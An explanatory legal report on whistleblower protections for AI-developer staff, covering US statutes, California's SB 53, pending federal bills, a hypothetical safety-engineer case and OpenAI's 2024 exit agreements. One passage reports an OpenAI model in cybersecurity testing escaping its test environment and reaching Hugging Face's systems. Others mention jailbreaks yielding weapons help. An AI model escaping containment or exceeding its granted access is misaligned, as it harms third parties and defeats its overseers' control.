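# Whistleblower protection laws for employees of AI developers

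## What a whistleblower law does and how to judge one

A whistleblower reports wrongdoing or danger they learned about through work to someone who can act on it. Whistleblower protection laws forbid employers from punishing people for these reports. Most of these laws in the United States cover particular industries, such as railways, food, nuclear power and finance. California has added one for people who work on the most capable AI systems, at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and several proposals are before Congress.

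*How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, by the legal research organisation LawAI, starts from the familiar case in which an employee notices that the company is breaking the law and tells the authorities. In many real cases, the person is a contractor, the danger breaks no law, or the report goes to a manager or a newspaper. A law written around the familiar case can leave all of these people unprotected.

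### Why a worker needs a statute

In every US state except Montana, employment is at will by default, so an employer may dismiss a worker at any time, for a poor reason or none, unless a contract or statute provides otherwise. Under that rule alone, an engineer fired for warning that a product is dangerous has no claim. Courts in many states make an exception when a dismissal violates a clearly established public policy, but the exception varies so much between states that, as LawAI points out, even a lawyer often cannot predict whether it will apply. No general federal statute protects whistleblowers at private companies.

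An anti-retaliation statute bars a company from dismissing an engineer because she reported a crime or danger. The company may still dismiss her for bad work, or close her whole team to save money. If it dismisses her for the report, she can usually sue or complain to a government agency, and she may win money or her old job back. The law interferes with freedom of contract, and the usual justification is that the public gains more from hearing about crimes and dangers than it loses from the interference.

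### Why AI developers raise the question

Before a developer releases a model, its own staff test what the model can do, including whether it will help with an attack or evade controls. They see the raw results, and they know whether managers cut the testing short. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by an expert group that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked for in 2024, observes that outsiders mostly learn what the company decides to tell them. It cites the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 large developers on how much they made public. The average score was 47% for information about risks, 31% for efforts to reduce those risks, and 15% for the effects of the models once in use.

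Those scores are two years old, and California now requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. Even with a published framework, most individual test results and near misses stay inside the company.

An incident in July 2026 lends the argument some support but also complicates it. An OpenAI model under cybersecurity testing escaped its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) imagine an employee who had seen the risk beforehand and told a government body, and conclude that it is unclear whether US law would have protected that person. They are advocates, and one of them runs an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, but the legal point does not depend on their sympathies. However, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in several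 days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, so the victim knew before the developer did. Insiders have the best view of test results and release decisions, but they are not always the first to learn of a problem.

### The basic terms

A protected disclosure is a report that an employer may not legally punish someone for making. Because statutes differ, the same email to a regulator can be protected in one state and grounds for dismissal in another.

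Retaliation means dismissal, demotion, threats, blacklisting or other harm done to a worker because of a protected disclosure. Most disputes are about whether the disclosure caused the harm. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and was for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell from these facts whether it was retaliation.

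Most whistleblower statutes use a standard of reasonable belief, which protects a report if a reasonable person with the same facts could have believed it, even if it proves mistaken. A law that protected only people who turned out to be right would protect very few, since hardly anyone can be certain in advance. Suppose a tester reports that a model gives dangerous help with chemistry, and a specialist later finds that the instructions would never have worked. The tester keeps her protection if a sensible colleague could have made the same error. Some statutes use a "good faith" standard instead, which puts more weight on whether the person was honest.

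Protection aims to leave whistleblowers no worse off for reporting, while a reward programme pays them a share of the penalties their reports lead to, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does for reports of securities fraud. The main AI bill in the Senate offers only protection, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). An AI employee might still earn a reward under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf when a company cheats it and keep part of what the suit recovers. But rewards come out of money that wrongdoers pay, so reporting a danger that breaks no law earns nothing.

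Laws commonly protect reports to an authority more strongly than disclosures to the press or the public. LawAI gives two reasons for this. If the law protected every disclosure, a company could obtain a rival's secrets by hiring one well-placed employee. Publishing the details of a dangerous capability could also help others reproduce it. But an authority may lack the staff or the will to act, in which case a protected report achieves little. Much of the pressure for new law came from people who did go public. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns.

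### Five questions for any statute

Five questions are enough to compare whistleblower laws: who is protected, what they may report, to whom, which contracts and secrecy rules the protection overrides, and what remedy is available. Bommasani and colleagues organise their discussion around eligibility, subject and reporting procedure, and deliberately leave out enforcement and nondisclosure agreements. That is reasonable for a general report on AI policy, but someone drafting a law needs to cover both, because a statute can do well on the other points and still fail on either of these.

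**Who is protected?** An outside researcher whom a developer invites to attack its model before release might find something alarming and tell a regulator. If the developer then closed her account, a law that covers only employees would not protect her. Sayidali and colleagues criticize the current federal bills for this gap, reading them to cover only people the company pays. Bommasani and colleagues note that wider coverage may require developers to build extra reporting channels for contractors and other third parties.

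**What may be reported?** LawAI gives a hypothetical in which internal tests show that a model, with a little jailbreaking (prompting that gets around its safeguards), can give very effective help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The company releases it anyway, and a safety tester warns the government. California's general whistleblower statute protects reports of broken laws, so it does not help her if the release broke none. Other US laws also protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even where no law has been broken. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, sets a much higher bar for danger. In outline, there must be a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

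One test of a whistleblower law is whom an employee can report to and still be protected. The property company Digital Realty dismissed Paul Somers, a vice-president, after he reported suspected securities violations to senior management. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that the anti-retaliation section of the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010, did not cover him because he had not reported to the SEC. Most employers ask staff to raise concerns internally first, as he did. A law can also fail by naming no recipient, which leaves employees to guess which agency handles AI. LawAI wants a hotline or a designated office for that reason.

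**Which contracts and secrets does the law override?** A law that bars a company from dismissing a whistleblower may still let the company sue her for breaking a nondisclosure agreement, a contract that forbids revealing confidential information. Technology firms routinely have new staff sign one. According to Sayidali and colleagues, a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that these agreements deter employees even when a court would refuse to enforce them, because employees do not know that. Trade secret law can also stop a whistleblower from speaking. Since 2016 a federal statute has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, so it does not cover warnings about dangers that are lawful.

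**What remedy does the law provide?** A whistleblower who wins her case after four years might get back her job and lost salary but not the shares the company cancelled, which could be worth several times that salary. Employees of private AI companies often cannot sell their shares on an open market and depend on sales the company arranges. Sayidali and colleagues think a court might read the federal bills as covering the loss of such shares, or might dismiss their value as speculative. They want a sentence added to the bills to settle the matter.

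### The test case

The people and the company in this case are invented.

A safety engineer works in San Francisco for a large frontier developer, which SB 53 defines as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and has over $500 million in annual revenue. She earns $300,000 a year and holds vested equity worth $2 million, which she can sell only when the company arranges a sale. She signed the company's standard nondisclosure agreement on her first day. Her work visa is tied to her job, and if the job ends she will usually have at most 60 days to find another sponsor, change her status or leave the country.

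The company is about to release a new model. Her team's tests convince her that the model is dangerous, because a user can get around its safeguards with modest effort and obtain serious help towards causing mass harm. Her manager has seen the results and disagrees. She has only a handful of test runs and cannot say how many people the model might hurt. She also cannot name a law that the release would break, because the company has followed its published safety framework and told the public nothing false. She is considering going to the company's internal channel, a state or federal agency, a member of Congress or a journalist.

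Three variants change her position and leave the danger as it is:

- A contractor in San Francisco ran the same tests. A staffing firm employs him, he holds no equity, and the developer can end his assignment with a phone call.
- A colleague in Dublin works for the developer's Irish subsidiary and has the same results on her screen. Irish and EU law govern her position.
- A colleague in London works for the British subsidiary, under UK law.

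The equity figure is realistic. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in 2024 when he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company.

The case is deliberately hard. If the engineer had found a forged safety report, California's general statute would probably protect her and there would be little to compare. The case may overstate how often the problem arises, since each new duty that legislators place on developers turns some lawful dangers into violations that existing statutes already cover.

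### Laws and bills

The federal proposals are the least settled. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions when it was introduced. In late September 2026 its sponsor, the Republican senator Chuck Grassley, tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block, and Legal 500 listed it as still pending on 5 November. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for rules on frontier models but little certainty about their scope or timing.

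A separate House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would replace the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to the office of its co-author Lori Trahan, cited in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico report that by November Trahan was rewriting the bill to override only less stringent state laws. California's AI whistleblower provisions are in SB 53, so their future may depend on that wording. The Senate also passed a bill for employees of federal contractors, which could apply to AI companies that work for the government (Congressional Record, 2026).

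| Law or bill | Where it applies | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower Protection Act | US federal employees | In force since 1989 |
| Energy Reorganization Act, section 211 | US nuclear industry | Protections date from 1978 |
| AIR21 | US aviation | In force since 2000 |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | US listed companies | In force since 2002 |
| Dodd-Frank Act | US securities law | In force since 2010 |
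| Defend Trade Secrets Act | US | In force since 2016 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) | US | Introduced 15 May 2025; pending in November 2026 |
| Whistleblower amendment to the annual defence bill | US | Introduced June 2026; defence bill unfinished in November |
| Great American AI Act | US | Discussion draft of 4 June 2026, since split into separate bills |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | US | Introduced 23 July 2026; under revision in November |
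| Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act (S. 4631) | US federal contractors | Passed the Senate 21 May 2026 |
| Labor Code section 1102.5 | California | In force |
| SB 1047 | California | Vetoed September 2024 |
| SB 53 | California | Signed September 2025; in force since 1 January 2026 |
| Labor Law section 740 | New York | In force; widened in January 2022 |
| RAISE Act | New York | Signed December 2025; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
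| Whistleblower Act | Illinois | In force; amended from January 2025 |
| Frontier AI safety law | Illinois | Enacted by September 2026 |
| Whistleblower Directive | European Union | Adopted 2019; national laws due by December 2021 |
| AI Act | European Union | In force since August 2024; duties apply in stages |
| Public Interest Disclosure Act | Great Britain | Passed 1998; in force since July 1999 |

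## Checking what existing US law already protects

An AI worker in the United States may already be protected by laws that do not mention AI. Her protection depends on the state she works in, whether her employer files reports with the SEC or sells to the federal government, and whether her concern fits a subject that one of the laws covers. A warning that a model is dangerous usually does not fit by itself, but it often does if the company has also told investors, customers or a government agency something false about the danger.

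### California's general statute

LawAI calls section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code the most important existing protection for staff at frontier developers, most of which are headquartered in California. The statute covers employees in every industry. According to the text on FindLaw, an employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that her information discloses a violation of a federal or state statute, or of a federal, state or local rule. The statute protects disclosures to a government agency, to someone with authority over her, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem, but not to a journalist.

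Some of the wording suits safety testers well. An employee is protected even if reporting problems is part of her job. The ban on retaliation also covers an employer that only suspects she has reported something or is about to. She is still protected if her manager has already seen the results. The California Supreme Court settled that point in 2023, in a case about a nightclub owner who fired a bartender and threatened to report her to the immigration authorities after she asked him for unpaid wages. The court held that her complaint counted as a disclosure even though he already knew he had not paid her.

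The standard of proof favours the worker too. According to the law firm Seyfarth's guide for employers, *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), since 2022 she has had to show only that retaliation was a contributing factor in her dismissal. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A court can award her legal fees, and she can receive a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation on top of her other remedies.

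The statute gives much weaker protection to people and subjects outside its core. A freelance tester who invoices the developer is not an employee and has no claim. An agency worker has a stronger position, because the definition of "employer" includes a client company that gets its workers from a labour contractor. A staff notice from CSUDH, a public university near Los Angeles, lists unsafe working conditions as a protected subject alongside violations of law, but only "with reference to employee safety or health", which leaves out danger to the public.

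Subdivision (g) removes protection when an employer acts against an employee for breaching the confidentiality of trade secrets, and it makes no exception for reports to an agency. Test results for an unreleased model may well be trade secrets, so a company could claim that it dismissed an employee for disclosing them rather than for raising the alarm.

### Fraud on investors

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose managers had deceived shareholders. Its whistleblower section, in Title 18 of the U.S. Code, applies to companies that have securities registered with the SEC or must file reports there, and to subsidiaries included in their consolidated accounts. It therefore covers Google DeepMind through its parent, Alphabet. An employee must reasonably believe that she is reporting mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, or a violation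 of an SEC rule or another federal law against shareholder fraud. She can report to a federal agency, a member of Congress, her supervisor or an internal investigator. If she wins a retaliation case, she gets her job back with the same seniority, lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal costs. The company cannot make her waive these rights or force the dispute into private arbitration.

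Suppose a listed developer's annual report tells investors that every model passes a set of safety tests before release, and a tester knows that managers skipped them. If she reports this, she is reporting a false statement to shareholders, and the missing tests are her evidence. This approach is weaker when the company has said nothing. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not breach the main SEC rule against misleading investors, although a half-truth can. Listed companies must also describe their material risks in their filings, so a tester could argue that leaving out a serious known danger breaks an SEC rule. She would need reasonable grounds for thinking that the danger mattered to investors.

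Employees of private companies have to rely on the Dodd-Frank Act. Its ban on retaliation, in the U.S. Code's *Protection of whistleblowers* (2020), begins with "No employer", so it is not limited to listed companies. The law against securities fraud also applies when private companies sell shares. If a private developer tells venture investors that its safeguards stopped every attack in testing, a tester who knows this is false can report it as a suspected securities violation.

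However, Dodd-Frank protects an employee as a whistleblower only if she reports the violation to the SEC in the manner its rules require. Paul Somers lost in *Digital Realty* because he had not done so. Under SEC rules in force since 2020, the report must be in writing and must come before the retaliation. An employee of a private developer who warns her manager, is fired, and only then writes to the SEC has no Dodd-Frank claim for the dismissal.

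According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Interprets Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections* (2018), Dodd-Frank offers employees who report to the SEC double back pay, a longer time to sue, and a direct route to federal court. The Supreme Court saw little hardship in requiring a report to the SEC, since someone who reports both internally and to the SEC is protected even if the company punishes her for the internal report. About 80% of the people who received SEC awards in 2016 had reported internally first. But the Congressional Research Service also notes that the ruling may encourage employees to skip internal reporting and go straight to the regulator. That would be a drawback for companies that want to hear about problems early.

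When a private developer goes public, Sarbanes-Oxley normally starts to protect its staff on the date its registration statement takes effect, because the company's duty to report to the SEC begins then. Under the statute's wording, filing for a listing is not enough. For companies that grew on private capital, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, a lawyer should look up the effective date in EDGAR, the SEC's public database of filings, and compare it with the date of the retaliation. From the effective date, employees can be protected even if they report investor fraud only internally.

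### Contractors and *Lawson v. FMR*

In *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014), the Supreme Court considered whether Sarbanes-Oxley protects people who work for a public company's contractors. Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang had worked for private firms that ran the Fidelity mutual funds, which filed reports with the SEC but had no employees. Lawson said her employer had driven her out after she questioned accounting methods that overstated the cost of running the funds. Zang said his employer had fired him for pointing out inaccuracies in a draft SEC filing. An appeals court had ruled that the statute protected only employees of the public company itself, a reading that covered almost no one in the mutual fund industry.

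The Supreme Court reversed that ruling. The statute provides that no contractor may discharge "an employee", and the majority read this to mean the contractor's own employee. It also drew on Enron's history, in which outside accountants and bankers had faced punishment for questioning their client. The dissent objected that this reading would also cover babysitters and gardeners who work for a public company's staff. The majority conceded that the grammar allowed this but doubted that such people would often come across shareholder fraud.

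Under *Lawson*, a staffing firm that supplies testers to Alphabet may not punish one of them for reporting a fraud on Alphabet's shareholders. A private AI developer might count as a contractor itself if it supplies a listed company. Suppose its engineer reports that the developer gave a listed customer false test results, which the customer then repeated to shareholders. She could rely on *Lawson*, but the Court did not decide how far "contractor" extends. The government had suggested covering only reports connected with the contractor's work for the public company. Later in 2014, a federal court in Pennsylvania rejected a claim by a contractor's employee who had reported that his firm was overbilling the drug company Merck, because his report did not concern shareholder fraud by Merck. The engineer's claim would likewise be weaker if the AI developer had less to do with the false statement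 to shareholders.

The best-known use of securities law by AI whistleblowers concerned employment contracts. The National Law Review's *An AI Whistleblower Bill is Urgently Needed* (2025) describes a complaint to the SEC alleging that OpenAI's employment agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. SEC Rule 21F-17 bars companies from impeding reports to the Commission, so the whistleblowers could cite a rule without proving anything about a model's safety.

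### Companies that take federal money

The False Claims Act bars retaliation against employees, contractors and agents who try to stop a company from defrauding the federal government. It applies to private companies, and courts generally protect internal complaints as well as lawsuits. If a developer certifies to an agency that its model meets the contract's security requirements, and a tester knows that it does not, the Act can protect her if she tries to correct the certification. A successful whistleblower gets her job back and double back pay. But the Act concerns false claims for government money, so it doesn't protect her if the developer has told its government customer the truth about a dangerous model.

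Section 4712 of title 41 of the U.S. Code is more promising. It protects employees of federal contractors, subcontractors and grant recipients who report waste, mismanagement or lawbreaking connected with a contract or grant. It also protects reports of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", and that clause does not mention the contract. Read literally, the section would protect an engineer at a company with any federal contract who reports a dangerous product, even if the product breaks no law. A court might still require a link between the danger and the government's contract, so a cautious lawyer would look for one.

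The law protects her only if she reports to someone on its list. Those listed include members of Congress, inspectors general (the internal watchdogs of federal agencies), the Government Accountability Office, law enforcement, the officials who manage the contract, and people inside the company responsible for investigating misconduct. The list does not include the press or state agencies with no law enforcement role. Her employer cannot make her sign these rights away. If it punishes her for reporting, she can complain to the agency's inspector general, and she can go to federal court if the agency denies relief or takes too long.

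A similar statute, section 4701 of title 10, covers contracts with the Defense Department and NASA. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, so these two sections may protect many employees of frontier AI developers. But both have exceptions for intelligence work, which is likely to include some of the most sensitive uses of AI.

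### Workplace safety and public policy

Section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act covers nearly all private employers and protects people who complain about hazards at work. The Labor Department's regulations exclude complaints that concern only the safety of the general public. A technician who complained that a developer's biology laboratory exposed staff to a pathogen would have a claim, unlike a colleague who complained only about what customers could do with the model. The remedy is also weak, because the worker has 30 days to complain to the Labor Department, which alone decides whether to sue.

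An employee whom no statute protects may still be able to sue for dismissal against public policy. In California, the policy must rest on a constitutional provision, a statute or a regulation made under one. In *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998), an inspector of aircraft parts said he was fired for telling managers that the company was shipping parts that had failed inspection. The California Supreme Court let him sue because federal aviation regulations already established a policy of safe aircraft manufacture. A successful claimant can recover damages for distress and sometimes punitive damages. An AI tester has far fewer safety rules to cite than Green had.

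### The engineer and the contractor

The table shows how each law applies to the San Francisco engineer, who can't point to a false statement or a broken law, and to the contractor who ran the same tests while working through a staffing firm.

| Law | Engineer | Contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Labor Code 1102.5 | No: she can name no violation | No, for the same reason, though the developer may count as his employer |
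| Sarbanes-Oxley | No: she has no evidence that investors were misled, even if the company is listed | No, though *Lawson* would help him if he had such evidence |
| Dodd-Frank | No: she knows of no securities violation to report to the SEC | No; with a violation to report, he would still have trouble suing a developer that is not his employer |
| False Claims Act | No: the developer has made no false claim for federal money | No, though the Act covers contractors by name |
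| 41 U.S.C. 4712 | Possibly, if the developer has a federal contract and she reports to a listed recipient | Possibly, if the staffing firm is itself a federal contractor or subcontractor |
| OSH Act 11(c) | No: the danger is to the public | No |
| Public policy | Unlikely without a statute or regulation to rely on | Unlikely, and he could normally sue only the staffing firm |

Section 4712 is the only one of these laws with a realistic chance of protecting the engineer, and even that protection is uncertain. She has only a handful of test runs and no estimate of the harm, which may not be enough to show a "specific" danger. She would also have to find out what contracts her employer holds before she sent anything.

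### Is the patchwork enough?

Bullock and Arnold's *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025), which argues for a new federal law, notes that industry had offered little pushback. The case that existing law is enough therefore rests mostly on the statutes, and it is stronger than it first looks. Section 1102.5 requires only a reasonable belief that someone has broken a law, and the United States has many laws against deception. Developers make many public statements about safety, any of which a tester may know to be false. SB 53 adds to these statements because large developers must publish the results of their risk assessments as well as their safety frameworks, as Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* (2026) notes. SB 53's own whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for safety risks, but an accountant who discovered that the company had broken its publication duties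 could report that under section 1102.5.

Bullock and Arnold illustrate the opposite view with a hypothetical case. A company finds that its new model can, with a little jailbreaking, carry out cyberattacks that would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. It adds weak safeguards, releases the model and misrepresents the test results to the public. Bullock and Arnold doubt that an employee who reported this confidentially would have any legal recourse if the company fired her. That seems too pessimistic for an employee in California. Lying about a product can break federal and state consumer protection law, and she needs only a reasonable belief that it does to be protected. Their argument is much stronger if the company says nothing false, as in LawAI's bioweapons example.

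Under existing law, employees can therefore safely report a company that lies about its test results, but they may have nothing they can safely report if it publishes alarming results and releases the model anyway, even though the model is just as dangerous. Bullock and Arnold expect gaps of this kind to last because law lags behind technology. They point to the music-sharing service Napster, which started in 1999, when nobody was sure that it was illegal. Successors with slightly different technology kept the question open until the Supreme Court ruled in 2005.

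Protection also depends on the state. New York's general statute, Labor Law section 740, also covers some dangers that don't violate any law, while a tester in a state with no comparable statute may have only the public-policy claim. The National Law Review article, which argues for a federal bill, is right that no federal law was written for OpenAI's whistleblowers. But it goes too far in claiming that they have "no explicit legal federal protections whatsoever", since Dodd-Frank covers anyone who reports a securities violation to the SEC.

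The practical objection is that employees have to decide whether to come forward before any court has ruled on whether they are protected. LawAI suggests that even people whom current law covers might be more willing to do so under a new statute that clearly named their situation. The engineer would be risking her salary, visa and perhaps her shares on a lawyer's guess about how a judge will read section 4712.

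## Contracts that keep departing employees silent

Nondisclosure agreements and nondisparagement clauses can both keep a whistleblower quiet. A nondisparagement clause forbids criticism of the company, even when the criticism rests on public facts. OpenAI used both until 2024 and threatened to take away the equity of departing staff who would not sign. The dispute that followed helped persuade members of Congress to take up AI whistleblowing.

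### The OpenAI exit agreements

OpenAI had asked departing staff since at least 2017 to promise never to criticise the company, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Anyone who signed also took on unlimited personal liability for later harm to the company's finances or reputation. Equity made the request hard to refuse. OpenAI staff often received most of their expected pay as equity, and they assumed they could keep vested equity, the part they had already earned by staying long enough.

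Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance, according to TIME, and refused to sign the exit agreement when he resigned in 2024. He estimated that the nearly $2 million of equity he risked was at least 85% of his family's net worth. He wanted to stay free to criticise the company later, although he did not yet know what he would say. He still owed OpenAI the confidentiality he had promised on joining, so refusing to sign preserved his right to voice opinions and cite public facts, but not to reveal internal test results.

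The news site Vox reported the terms on 17 May 2024. Its reporter wrote that a former employee would break the agreement merely by acknowledging that it existed (quoted on the blog of software developer Willison, 2024), so someone who had signed could not explain her silence.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised the next day. He said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then obtained company documents that were hard to reconcile with his account. A termination letter signed by Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, gave departing staff 60 days to sign a release of claims or lose their vested units. In two cases the exit documents expired after seven days, and company representatives resisted requests for more time.

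One former employee refused the first agreement and sought legal advice. The company then warned him that he would be unable to join future tender offers, the company-arranged sales that staff depend on to turn equity into cash. In April 2023, Altman had signed papers for the holding company that managed staff equity. They let OpenAI cut the equity of anyone it dismissed to zero and decide who could join a sale. Altman's statement that OpenAI never took back vested equity may well be accurate, but a company that controls every sale can put pressure on equity holders without canceling their equity. His statement about what he knew remains in dispute. Twelve former employees asked in April 2025 to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (Fortune, 2025), and one of them challenged Altman's statement about what he knew in a court declaration.

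Within a week of the first report, OpenAI dropped nondisparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released former staff from existing ones, unless the clause bound both sides. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described this as releasing most past employees. Outsiders cannot easily count the rest, because people still under a secret agreement may not be free to say so. Vox also noted that OpenAI had not firmly promised to keep tender offers open to critics, although a spokesperson said the company did not expect to stop letting former staff sell at the same price as everyone else.

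### From the open letter to the bills

Eleven of the 13 people who signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June 2024 were current or former OpenAI staff. All four who still worked there signed anonymously. The letter asked AI companies for four commitments:

- to make and enforce no agreement that forbids criticism about risks, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity;
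- to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- to let staff raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The signatories accepted that staff should use the anonymous route first once it existed. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders explains how he and his fellow signatories distinguished trade secrets from other confidential information. He uses "trade secrets" only for information that would help another organisation copy a system. Confidential information is much broader and includes internal discussions and details of safety measures that give no competitive advantage. An ordinary nondisclosure agreement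 covers both, so a company can describe it as protecting trade secrets even when it also hides a dispute about testing.

The letter asked for voluntary promises, but the next step relied on existing law. On 1 July, lawyers for one or more anonymous whistleblowers wrote to the chair of the SEC about the whistleblowers' complaint over OpenAI's agreements. Associated Press (2024) obtained this letter from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, along with his statement that the agreements "must change". Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August to test the allegation that staff needed the company's consent to inform federal authorities. He asked how many employees had requested consent since 2023 and whether the company had granted it, and requested copies of any revised agreements.

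Ten months later, Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. In *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), the office of Senator Chris Coons, the bill's Democratic co-sponsor, identifies restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements as the problem the bill addresses. Bullock and Arnold also trace the bill to the controversy over OpenAI's papers, but that was not the only cause. Grassley had criticised restrictive agreements in government for more than a decade, and Coons stressed how much more companies know about their products than regulators do. In an interview transcribed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *ICYMI* (2025), Grassley said the legislation was not about ending companies' rights to confidentiality.

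### The SEC rule against silencing agreements

SEC Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, prohibits impeding reports to the agency, for example by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. A company can break the rule through the wording of an agreement alone. In its first case under the rule, the SEC fined KBR, an engineering contractor, although the agency knew of no employee whom the wording had stopped from reporting.

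| Company | Year | Conduct | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| KBR | 2015 | Threatened discipline for witnesses in internal investigations who discussed them without the legal department's approval | $130,000 |
| Brink's | 2022 | Made staff sign nondisclosure agreements that set damages of $75,000 for a breach | $400,000 |
| Monolith Resources | 2023 | Had departing staff give up their right to whistleblower rewards | $225,000 |
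| D. E. Shaw | 2023 | Withheld deferred pay unless departing staff declared that they had filed no complaint with an agency | $10 million |
| J.P. Morgan Securities | 2024 | Had clients sign settlements that stopped them from approaching the SEC on their own initiative | $18 million |

Monolith was privately held, so private AI developers cannot assume that they are exempt from the rule. Much like OpenAI, the investment firm D. E. Shaw made staff sign an agreement to collect money they had been counting on. Sayidali and colleagues report that the SEC brought a record number of these cases in fiscal year 2024, but that companies continue to write such terms because the terms still work.

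The rule protects only contact with the SEC about securities violations, so an agreement that stops a tester from warning a health agency or a journalist does not break it. A company can comply by adding one sentence that preserves the right to contact the SEC and leaving the rest of the clause unchanged. Enforcement also depends on the SEC's priorities, because the penalties come from the agency's own cases.

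### Labour law and the Speak Out Act

The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions, whether or not they belong to a union. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, applied it to exit agreements in *McLaren Macomb* (2023). A Michigan hospital had offered severance to 11 workers it was letting go if they agreed not to disparage it or reveal the agreement's terms. The Board held that an employer breaks the law merely by offering such an agreement.

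That ruling still stands, but it has less support. A federal appeals court upheld the result in 2024 but did not decide whether the Board had been right to abandon its earlier, more lenient position. In February 2025 the Board's acting general counsel withdrew the guidance that had read the decision broadly. The Board gained a Republican majority that December and can overrule the decision, so a lawyer should check the Board's latest rulings before relying on it.

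Even if applied in full, the decision would help few safety testers. The Act excludes supervisors and independent contractors, and it protects criticism of a product much less than criticism of working conditions. In *NLRB v. Local Union No. 1229* (1953), the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking their station's programmes without mentioning their labour dispute. An engineer who tells the public that a model is dangerous seems to be in a similar position. She would have a better argument if she and her colleagues objected together to working nights to finish tests before a launch.

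The Speak Out Act of 2022, which is narrower still, stops courts from enforcing nondisclosure and nondisparagement clauses in sexual harassment and assault disputes, and only if the parties signed the clause before the dispute arose. It does not apply to disputes about model safety. It is useful mainly as a precedent, because it shows that Congress has been willing to make a silencing clause unenforceable for a chosen subject and leave the rest of the contract alone.

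### California's limits

Section 12964.5 of California's Government Code prohibits employers from using nondisparagement clauses or exit agreements to stop employees from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. It covers any conduct that the employee has reasonable cause to believe is unlawful. An exit agreement that restricts what someone may say about working conditions must include a sentence preserving the right to disclose such conduct. The employer must also give the employee at least five business days to consult a lawyer. OpenAI's seven-day deadline would usually have met that minimum.

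This statute would have made an exit agreement like OpenAI's unlawful if it lacked the required sentence, but it would not have outlawed a ban on discussing lawful dangers. Section 432.5 of the Labor Code adds some support by forbidding employers to make staff sign terms that the employer knows the law prohibits. SB 53 separately bars frontier developers from using contracts to stop certain staff from reporting catastrophic risks. An employee with a concern that these laws don't cover has to argue that enforcing her silence would violate public policy. Bullock and Arnold think there is some chance that a court would agree.

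### Taking back equity

Companies can normally cancel unvested equity when someone leaves. In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), a stockbroker took part of his pay in restricted shares and resigned before they vested. The California Supreme Court let the bank keep the shares because he had not yet earned them. An employee who is thinking of speaking out therefore has a reason to wait until their equity vests. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about AI, told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his equity would have vested.

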